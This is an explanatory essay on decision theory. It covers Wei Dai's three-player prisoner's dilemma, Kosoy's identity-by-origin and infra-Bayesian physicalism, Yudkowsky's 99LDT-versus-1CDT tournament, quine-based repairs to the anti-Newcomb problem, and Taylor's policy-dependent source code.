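|---|---|---|---|
| A defector | Cooperate | 6 | 2.5 |
| A TDT agent | Cooperate | 5 | 5 |

The human does better by submitting the defector. It gets 6 against either of Omega's AIs, which get 5 against each other and 0 against the defector. Wei Dai added that a TDT player should submit the same program as a CDT player, since both can see how Omega's AIs will respond to the source code. The result depends on Omega's AIs not knowing which opponent they face. If they knew when they were facing the defector, they would defect against it, and the human would do better with a TDT agent.

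Wei Dai took this as evidence that TDT isn't reflectively consistent. He thought a TDT agent would turn itself into something that defects if it had to play the game itself and could modify itself first. Yudkowsky answered that an agent with a good reason to do this would also have a good reason to defect without modifying itself. Wei Dai replied that the modification was meant to make the agent indistinguishable from one that had been a CDT agent all along. Another participant doubted that this disguise would work, because Omega's AIs could infer that a program with that code had probably come from such a scheme.

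Kosoy's theory recommends the defector if the precursor is whoever submits the third AI. When Wei Dai raised the game in the thread under *Identity and quining in UDT*, Kosoy wrote the submitter's expected payoff like this:

```
U = (1/3) * ( PD(A, B1(A)) + PD(A, B2(A)) )
```

Here *A* is the submitted AI, *B1* and *B2* are Omega's AIs, and *PD* is the payoff to the first player named. Omega's AIs take *A* as an input because they read its source code. Each of the three pairings has probability 1/3, and the pairing of Omega's two AIs gives the submitter nothing. The submitter's expected payoff is therefore (6 + 6)/3 = 4 for a defector and (5 + 5)/3 ≈ 3.33 for a TDT agent.

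According to Kosoy, Omega's AIs end up cooperating whatever *A* is. A short calculation confirms this for the simplest submissions. Each of Omega's AIs controls half of its possible opponents, so cooperating raises the probability that its opponent cooperates by 0.5, well above the 0.2 needed to make cooperating the better choice. If the human submitted an AI that always cooperated, Omega's AIs would still prefer to cooperate, because cooperating would be worth 5 and defecting 3.5.

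A successor that follows Kosoy's theory can work this out, or at least find no strong link between its precursor's output and what Omega's AIs do. Its expected payoff is then highest if it supposes that its precursor output a program that always defects, so it defects. If the human had instead submitted an agent that identifies itself by its source code and runs the same TDT program as Omega's AIs, that agent would have treated its choice as determining all three moves. It would have seen a choice between payoffs of 5 and 1, and cooperated.

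### When every builder reasons this way

In his 2009 replies to Wei Dai, Yudkowsky asked how the two TDT agents came to exist if submitting a defector is always the sensible choice. In the puzzle, Omega puts them there. In a world where builders produce all the agents, following the recommendation to defect could eliminate the cooperators that make defecting worthwhile.

Suppose each AI plays against a random opponent, and a share *s* of opponents come from builders who reason the same way as its own builder. The rest are TDT agents that cooperate. If a builder produces a cooperator, so do the builders who reason as she does, and her AI gets 5. If she produces a defector, they do too, and her AI gets 6 against the TDT agents and 1 against the other defectors, for an average of 6 − 5*s*. That average is 5.95 when *s* is 0.01 and 3.5 when *s* is 0.5. The builder should therefore produce a defector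 only if fewer than a fifth of opponents come from builders like her.

If every builder reasons alike, *s* is 1. Defectors then get 1 each and cooperators get 5, so Kosoy's theory recommends cooperating. The theory treats the builders as symmetric precursors, so supposing that one of them produced a defector means supposing that they all did. It recommends defecting in Wei Dai's game because the submitter is the only builder whose choice is open, so the same advice wouldn't be right for a whole population of submitters.

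Yudkowsky reached a similar view without the formula. He suggested that belonging to a small group whose members reason alike, but whose reasoning doesn't correlate with anyone else's, might help an agent get away with defection. But he added that if all small groups reason this way, they form one large group. An agent also can't leave a large group by basing its decision on random noise, because the others would have the same motive to try it.

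Yudkowsky raised the possibility that Omega's AIs might also change what the human submits by threatening to defect if the human submits a defector. The human would then get 1 from submitting a defector and 5 from submitting a TDT agent. If the human submits a defector anyway, carrying out the threat leaves Omega's AIs with 1 instead of 2.5. If the human would always submit a defector without the threat but gives in to it with probability *t*, the AIs' expected payoff from making the threat is 5*t* + (1 − *t*), or 1 + 4*t*, which exceeds 2.5 only if *t* is above 0.375. Yudkowsky described the question of who acts first in such negotiations as an open problem.

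Another participant in the discussion imagined two parallel universes full of TDT agents. In one, a child called Alice is born with TDT. In the other, a random mutation makes a child called Bob use CDT. Both look like their neighbours and play many prisoner's dilemmas with them. Bob seems to have the better life, and threatening evolution won't stop it from producing more people like him, because evolution doesn't respond to incentives. The neighbours will keep cooperating until about 80% of the population are defectors, because until then more than a fifth of each TDT agent's opponents still follow TDT.

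Yudkowsky's strongest reply was that Bob's success doesn't prove greater rationality. A TDT agent may still do best to cooperate if it only rarely faces a piece of cardboard with "D" written on it. The cardboard will then "win" without being more rational than the agent. He granted that a piece of cardboard marked "take one box" does better than a CDT agent in Newcomb's problem, but asked who decides what to write on it. In Wei Dai's game, the human decides, and she chooses a defector because she has predicted how Omega's AIs will respond. The intelligence is therefore in her choice, not in the program she submits. This supports Kosoy's practice of judging a program from its builder's position.

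### Ninety-nine against one

Yudkowsky later conceded more in *99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament as arguable counterexample* (2016), which discussed a larger version of the problem that he credited to Wei Dai. Ninety-nine agents follow a logical decision theory (LDT), a general name for theories like TDT and UDT, and one agent follows CDT. Each plays a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against all the others without knowing any opponent's code.

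With the payoffs above, each LDT agent cooperates with 98 others like it and with the CDT agent, and gets 490. If it defected, so would the other LDT agents, and it would get 99. The CDT agent defects against 99 cooperators and gets 594. Since the CDT agent faces one more cooperator than an LDT agent, Yudkowsky also considered a more even comparison, in which a newcomer plays against 98 LDT agents. An LDT newcomer gets 490 and a CDT newcomer gets 588.

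A reader, Jaime Sevilla Molina, didn't see how the LDT agents were losing. He used payoffs of 2 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection; if only one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. He calculated that an LDT agent would get 198 by cooperating and 100 by defecting. The correct totals are 196 and 99, since one of its 99 opponents is the CDT agent, but his argument still holds. Cooperating is the right choice for an LDT agent that wants as much as possible for itself. It loses only if its aim is to finish ahead of the CDT agent.

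Yudkowsky offered two reasons not to count the tournament in CDT's favour. One is that a slightly different algorithm, LDT-Prime, which doesn't see its choices as correlated with those of the LDT agents, also defects in the tournament. It does as well as the CDT agent there and better than CDT in problems like Newcomb's. So the CDT agent has an advantage in the tournament because it differs from the other agents, not because it uses CDT.

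This argument needs a rule for when two algorithms make matching choices, which Kosoy tries to supply with his definitions. If a small change to the code leaves LDT-Prime in the group, it should cooperate. If the change removes it, then LDT agents written by different programmers may not cooperate with one another either, since their code will also differ. Wei Dai has pointed out that the claim that UDT agents cooperate would then have little practical importance.

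One way to specify LDT-Prime is to have it identify itself by its origin. Its builder writes it on her own, for reasons unconnected with those of the other builders, and tells it to choose as if its choice determined what she wrote. In the tournament it defects, because the LDT agents would cooperate no matter what she wrote. In Newcomb's problem it takes one box, because Omega simulates what she wrote. But if 99 builders reasoned their way to LDT-Prime together, their agents would be in the same position as the original 99 LDT agents and would cooperate with one another.

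The other reason Yudkowsky gave is that the tournament is unfair to the LDT agent, which faces 98 players that mirror its choice, while the CDT agent faces none. He compared this to a case in which Omega bombed an orphanage two days ago if the LDT algorithm's output is to pick up a $20 bill lying in the street. An LDT agent leaves the bill, while a CDT agent picks it up on the grounds that Omega has already gone. The CDT agent considers the situation fair because it thinks anyone who picks up the bill gets the same result, but the LDT agent considers it unfair because the consequences depend on which algorithm the passer-by runs.

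The $20 bill has the same structure as the anti-Newcomb problem, because Omega runs a fixed theory no matter who is walking past. If Omega ran some other theory, an agent that identifies itself by its origin will pick up the bill, since nothing its builder wrote could have saved the orphanage. The troubling case is when Omega ran Kosoy's own theory. By her standard, the agent should still pick up the bill, because no single builder can change that theory's output. But that output is then to take the $20, so Omega has bombed the orphanage. Manfred's objection, that the theory's output should be the one with the best overall result, is much harder to dismiss here than when the stake was an extra $999,000.

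Yudkowsky conceded that even the $20 bill seems enough to refute the strict claim that LDT agents end up rich on every problem that is fair by CDT's standards, and on some others. He also admitted that the tournament seems in some sense natural or realistic. In 2009, by contrast, he had wanted to say that Wei Dai's three-player game was outside the class of problems TDT was supposed to solve.

### Meeting an alien AI

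Kosoy doubted that the three-player game was a realistic model of bargaining between agents in different universes. She argued that in such bargaining, an agent knows whom it is cooperating with. An AI that fills its universe with things humans value does so to cooperate with an AI that serves human values. To cooperate with an AI that wants paperclips, it would have to make paperclips.

Wei Dai answered that the game was more like a meeting in space between an AI built by humans and one built by aliens, where each side chooses whether to arm. If most AIs in the universe follow UDT, each may be willing to cooperate with a stranger, since the stranger probably follows UDT too. But humans aren't yet UDT agents, so they might do better to build an AI that takes advantage of this willingness.

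Whether they would succeed depends on how many alien designers have had the same thought, and nobody knows how to estimate that. In 2009, Yudkowsky suspected that most designers who succeed in building an AI that shares their values would have considered such correlations, and so might already form a large group. He also thought that most AIs in the universe might be accidents that pursue worthless goals. If nobody could tell these from the AIs that share their designers' values, the careful designers might be few enough to get away with defecting.

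Yudkowsky wouldn't have tried this in real life with the understanding he had then. He would consider at most a design that didn't automatically correlate its builders with groups they didn't already belong to. He compared a lack of correlation to a nonrenewable resource that programmers should not waste. A builder who writes an ordinary UDT agent wastes it, because her AI treats even coincidental copies as itself. Kosoy's definition, published six years later, avoids this.

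## Repairs that keep the source code

Kosoy later returned to identifying an agent by its source code. In *Identity and quining in UDT*, she had said that an agent's program contains too little information to define the agent. Six years later, she and Alexander Appel published *infra-Bayesian physicalism* (IBP), a theory in which an agent obtains its own program by quining and then looks for that program in the world. She still thinks the anti-Newcomb problem, in which Omega simulates a fixed UDT program no matter who is playing, needs a solution. But she now thinks the solution might lie in which program one writes, without reference to the agent's origin.

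She also came to defend UDT in general terms. When Wei Dai later suggested that UDT might have been a wrong turn, she answered that none of the old formal versions was right, but that work since then had only strengthened the case that UDT is "morally" correct, meaning that the intuition behind it and much of its advice are sound.

### How an IBP agent finds itself

IBP starts from the complaint Kosoy made in 2014 about agents that stand outside their world. Such an agent's hypotheses must predict its own observations, and the laws of physics alone don't do that. The agent also needs *bridge rules*, which translate particles or fields into observations such as the pixels of its camera. Kosoy described one odd result in a 2022 podcast interview, Filan's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. If somebody throws a towel over the camera, all the pixels go black. This is a very simple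 event from the agent's point of view, so the agent takes seriously the hypothesis that the laws of physics change whenever it happens. A physicist would dismiss that hypothesis at once, because nothing is special about one dark camera.

An IBP agent's hypotheses describe the world from outside. Each is a joint belief about the physical world and about what every program outputs, and the two are linked. For instance, if a computer is working out a sum, the number that will appear on its screen depends on the result. When the agent doesn't know a result, it keeps a set of probability distributions instead of a single one (*Knightian uncertainty*). It judges each option by the worst expected outcome across the set.

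The link between programs and physics gives a test for whether the world is running a given program. The world is running the program if the physical world would look different depending on whether the program outputs 0 or 1. In Kosoy's example, an agent wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. It supposes that its own program, given a red room as input, outputs raising the left hand, and then that it outputs raising the right. If the world would look different in the two cases, the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room.

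Whether the world runs a program can also be a matter of degree. Suppose raising the left hand leads to physical state *a* with probability 0.7 and to *c* with probability 0.3, while raising the right hand leads to *b* with probability 0.7 and to *c* with probability 0.3. The two distributions overlap by 0.3, so the world runs the program with probability at least 0.7. The test only works for programs whose results are uncertain. Kosoy remarks that the answer for 2 + 2 is always yes.

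This machinery lets Kosoy answer Manfred, who told her in 2015 that the real gap was the lack of a theory of logical counterfactuals. To suppose that its program outputs 0, an IBP agent discards every distribution in its set that gives any probability to the output 1, so it doesn't have to divide by a probability that may be zero. The method requires the agent to be uncertain about its own future behaviour, but an agent that can't run its own code in advance will have that uncertainty. An agent that reasons about its precursor is less likely to meet this requirement, because it may be able to simulate the precursor.

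An IBP agent can still use its origin as evidence. Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, object that an agent on the older model takes its own existence for granted and so can't learn anything from a theory that explains it. People do learn from such theories. Evolution explains how humans came to exist, and it also predicts that heavy use of antibiotics will produce resistant bacteria. An IBP agent can likewise favour hypotheses on which something would have produced its program. It still uses the program itself to work out what its choice determines.

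### Which runs the agent answers for

An IBP agent exists wherever the world runs its program, but there is no fact about how many copies of it exist. Kosoy told Filan that one copy with a given input is the same situation as eighty copies with that input. She asks us to imagine two servers in different rooms, then side by side, and then a single computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors. There is no clear point at which two copies become one. The robot in the lever puzzle therefore still treats the stranger's identical robot as itself, and IBP alone doesn't help a builder who minds losing the $10.

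IBP does narrow identity by source code in another way. Under Kosoy's equation 1, a policy specifies the program's output for every possible input, including inputs that contain false memories. Kosoy and Appel reject this because it would stop an agent from learning. Suppose a robot remembers pressing a switch and seeing a light come on. If the robot must allow that somebody might be running its program with an invented memory, it can't conclude much about the switch.

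They therefore count a run only if its memories are real. The world must have run the program at each earlier stage of the remembered history, and the program must have given the outputs that the history records. The computer the agent uses for its calculations must also have returned correct answers. Going to sleep doesn't break the history, because only the sequence of observations and actions matters, and it continues from the same point when the agent wakes.

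In one thought experiment, Omega takes the program of a robot that would never rob a bank and runs it with a memory of having robbed one. Omega gives the robot's owner a prize if the program would return the money. A UDT robot cares about its answer because it determines whether the owner gets the prize. An IBP robot treats this run as outside its control because its program would never have produced the remembered robbery. Kosoy and Appel show that such impossible inputs don't affect how their rule evaluates a policy, but they call the rule tentative because this is the only result they have in its favour.

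The theory also has a problem unrelated to Omega. An IBP agent can be certain that the world is running a program but never that it isn't, since a more detailed description of the world might always reveal another run. Because the agent plans for the worst case, wanting a program not to run would be pointless. So, other things equal, it can never consider running more programs worse, a requirement Kosoy and Appel call the *monotonicity principle*. For example, a selfish agent whose only possible experiences are of a red room and a green room must rank experiencing neither as the worst outcome and experiencing both as the best, however unpleasant it finds green. People, however, can easily imagine fates worse than death. A year after publishing the theory, Kosoy called this the strongest objection to it and said that every solution she knew required accepting something philosophically strange.

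### One definition, many programs

Kosoy's new approach to the anti-Newcomb problem, given in a later LessWrong comment, relies on the fact that different quines can fit the same description. If we rename the variable `s` to `t` throughout the self-printing program shown earlier, the new program also "prints exactly its own text", but that text is different. So the description doesn't pick out one program, or even one function. The same is true of "the program that works out what would follow from each of its own possible outputs and chooses the best". Two programmers can write different programs that fit this description, and each program will reason about itself.

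Kosoy infers that IBP, as a theory of what to do, can give more than one answer to the same problem. She suggests this *might* deal with the anti-Newcomb problem and Wei Dai's three-player prisoner's dilemma. A UDT or IBP agent built on one quine loses to CDT in these problems, but an agent built on another quine might do as well as CDT.

To see how this could work, call two such programs UDT-1 and UDT-2. Omega simulates UDT-1, and UDT-2 is the player:

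```
def U():
    closed_box = 1000000 if UDT_1("boxes") == "one" else 0
    if UDT_2("boxes") == "one":
        return closed_box
    return closed_box + 1000
```

Suppose both programs correctly identify this as their world and try to maximize *U*(). UDT-1 finds itself only in the line that fills the closed box. It answers "one" because that gives the player at least $1,000,000, while "both" gives at most $1,000. UDT-2 finds itself only in the lines that make the choice. If it treats the contents of the closed box as fixed, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, so it takes both and gets $1,001,000, as a CDT agent would. The two programs share a rule and a goal but give opposite answers because they occupy different places in the world.

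Suppose instead that UDT-2 expects UDT-1 to give the same answer as it does. It then expects $1,000,000 from taking one box and $1,000 from taking both, so it takes one. UDT-1 also answers "one", as expected, so UDT-2 never finds out that it could have had another $1,000. Either belief leads to behaviour consistent with it. By the earlier calculation for equation 2, UDT-2 takes both boxes only if switching its choice from "both" to "one" raises the probability of UDT-1 answering "one" by less than 0.001. This condition is hard to meet when the two programs may differ only in the name of a variable.

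If the condition can be met, the idea would also change the outcome of the case that Manfred and Kosoy argued about, where Omega simulates the correct theory, XDT. Kosoy had accepted that everyone would leave with $1,000. But if many quines implement XDT, Omega has to choose one to simulate. That quine would answer "one", and every XDT player would leave with at least $1,000,000. The player running the simulated quine would get $1,000 less than the others, so by Kosoy's old standard it would be the wrong program to build for this problem, even though it follows the correct theory.

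### Who chooses the quine?

An agent can't use IBP to decide which quine to be, because it can only apply the theory once it has a program to look for. A player that runs UDT-1 finds itself both in Omega's simulation and in the choice of boxes, and takes one box, which is correct from its perspective. Only the builder, who hasn't yet settled on UDT-1, can see that UDT-2 would earn more.

This repair also needs a builder, but she has less to do than in 2015. Under equation 3, the successor needs its precursor's text and has to imagine the precursor producing something else. Here the builder chooses a quine once, and the program she writes need not contain anything about her. If she knows that Omega simulates UDT-1, she writes UDT-2. If she only knows that Omega has picked one of *N* quines, she can choose one at random. If the two choices match, the agent gets $1,000,000. Otherwise, it gets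 $1,001,000 if it treats the other quine as independent. With a thousand quines, the average payoff is $1,000,999.

A random choice also makes a stranger's program unlikely to match hers by accident, which removes most of the worry about coincidental copies. Kosoy's 2015 proposal to give an agent a random password has a similar effect. In both cases, the random text has to affect how the agent reasons about itself, since a password in an unread comment changes nothing.

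Builders who all choose their own quines may lose the cooperation that made UDT attractive. If UDT-1 and UDT-2 meet in a prisoner's dilemma and each treats the other's move as fixed, both defect and get 1 instead of 5. A good theory of logical uncertainty could perhaps separate this case from the anti-Newcomb problem. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs have symmetric positions and the same reasons, so each should expect the other to reach the same conclusion, whereas in the anti-Newcomb problem one program fills a box and the other chooses boxes. But the repair needs a theory that implies a strong link between the programs' decisions in the prisoner's dilemma and almost none in the anti-Newcomb problem, and Kosoy's comment doesn't supply one.

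### The three-player dilemma again

The same reasoning applies to Wei Dai's game, in which a human submits an AI to play against two that Omega has made. If Omega's AIs both run the same quine and the human submits a different one, the submitted AI may see no link between its move and theirs. If so, it defects against two cooperators and gets 6 when it plays, the same as a CDT agent. By picking the quine, the human does what Kosoy's precursor did.

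Kosoy gave Wei Dai a more detailed account of the game using what she calls infra-Bayesian haggling. It describes how such agents learn to play with one another, and it doesn't depend on how they find their programs in the world. She had told Filan that she didn't expect the physicalist part of her theory to add much to the study of agents that read each other's code. In haggling, each player starts by demanding the highest payoff it could get and gradually lowers its demand. Once a group of players can guarantee what all its members are demanding, the group fixes its strategy, and the remaining players keep lowering their demands.

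The outcome depends on how fast they do this. Kosoy gives the moves in each case, and the payoffs below are the ones used earlier for an AI that has been drawn to play.

| How the players lower their demands | Moves | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| All at the same pace | All cooperate | 5 each |
| Two at the same pace and one much more slowly | Two cooperate, the slow one defects | 2.5, 2.5 and 6 |
| All at very different paces | All defect | 1 each |

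If all three players lower their demands to 5 together, they can guarantee that by cooperating, and they stop there. If one player still demands 6, the other two lower their demands to 2.5, the average they can guarantee by cooperating whatever the third does, and the slow player then takes advantage of them. If the fastest player's demand falls to 1 before anyone is ready to cooperate with it, it settles for defecting on its own, and the others may end up defecting too.

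A CDT agent that could choose how to haggle could therefore pick a version that does no worse in this game than CDT itself. But if every player can choose, each would like to be the slow one. Kosoy compares this to the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. She began the analysis by apologizing for having earlier shared something "half-baked" that turned out to be partly wrong.

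Wei Dai found it plausible, provided that the mathematics works out and Kosoy can do something about monotonicity. He also asked how an agent should choose its prior, the beliefs it starts with, since these affect how quickly it lowers its demands. He said he would find an arbitrary choice unsatisfying. Kosoy replied that the choice is clearly subjective, because no prior is best in every universe. So here too, whether the agent does as well as CDT depends on something its theory leaves open, which must be settled by its builder or whatever else produced it.

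### Advice for people, and a description of them

In the comment about quines, Kosoy also says that an agent's inability to read its own source code is not really an issue, and gives different reasons for two uses of IBP.

As advice, IBP tells a person to follow a procedure, which can obtain its own text by quining even if the person's brain can't. Kosoy describes this as creating an IBP agent inside oneself, with one's own prior and utility function. But a person may not carry out the procedure, as with the host of the rootkit. This weakens the link between the choices of two people who adopt it, but doesn't necessarily break it. Suppose each follows the procedure with probability *r* and otherwise defects. For someone following it, cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma is worth 5*r* and defecting is worth 1, so cooperation is the better advice as long as *r* is above 0.2.

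Used as a description, IBP lets an observer judge how well an agent pursues some goal. Kosoy and Appel define *physicalist intelligence* by comparing the agent's policy with policies drawn at random. If a random policy has probability *p* of doing at least as well, the agent's intelligence is −log *p*. With logarithms to base 2, an agent that only one random policy in 1,024 can match has an intelligence of 10. This calculation requires the observer, but not the agent, to know the agent's source code. Nobody has a human's source code, so this answer removes an objection in principle but doesn't solve the practical problem.

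An agent might also be able to learn its source code. *Gauguin, Descartes, Bayes* (Chandra, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a "gauguine", a probabilistic program that starts out ignorant of its own source code and infers it while repeatedly trying to guess it. This shows that a program can come to know its own text without quining, though it is a long way from a person inferring how a brain works.

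### Source code that depends on the policy

Jessica Taylor's second alternative to logical counterfactuals, *policy-dependent source code*, also keeps the source code. Her agent holds each program's output fixed and leaves open which program it has, unlike an IBP agent, which holds its program fixed and leaves its output open.

If the robot in Newcomb's problem had taken both boxes, its code would have been different. Omega would have simulated that different code and left the closed box empty, so the robot takes one box. In the anti-Newcomb problem, Omega simulates UDT whatever code the robot has. If the UDT program would have been the same even with different code in the robot, the robot takes both boxes. In 2015, Kosoy wanted identity by origin to give these two answers. The robot reaches them without assuming anything false about what a program outputs.

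A commenter who discussed the idea with Taylor asked how far back the change goes, since if the robot had been running different source code, the person who programmed it would have had to be different too. Taylor agreed that the change extends all the way back in time. The commenter also suspected that the control involved might be imaginary, and Taylor replied that she was describing an agent that believes it has control. The commenter had some sympathy with the idea that a choice can affect the past, and had argued elsewhere that because physics is nearly reversible, it is reasonable to say that taking one box causes the box to be full.

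Letting the programmer vary makes the robot's decision depend on *why* she would have written something else. If she had made a typo, the rest of the world could have stayed almost the same. If she had learned a different decision theory from her teacher, the teacher's other students might also have written different programs, including the one that Omega calls UDT. Let *h* be the probability that the UDT program would also have taken both boxes in the imagined world. Taking both boxes is then worth $1,000,000(1 − *h*) + $1,000, and taking one is worth $1,000,000, so taking both is better only if *h* is below 0.001.

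Kosoy's 2015 equations avoid this regress by stopping at the precursor. The precursor's own program and everything before it stay the same, and only its output changes. This requires supposing something mathematically false. Taylor's agent avoids supposing a falsehood, but it needs a rule for choosing among the many pasts that could have given it different code.
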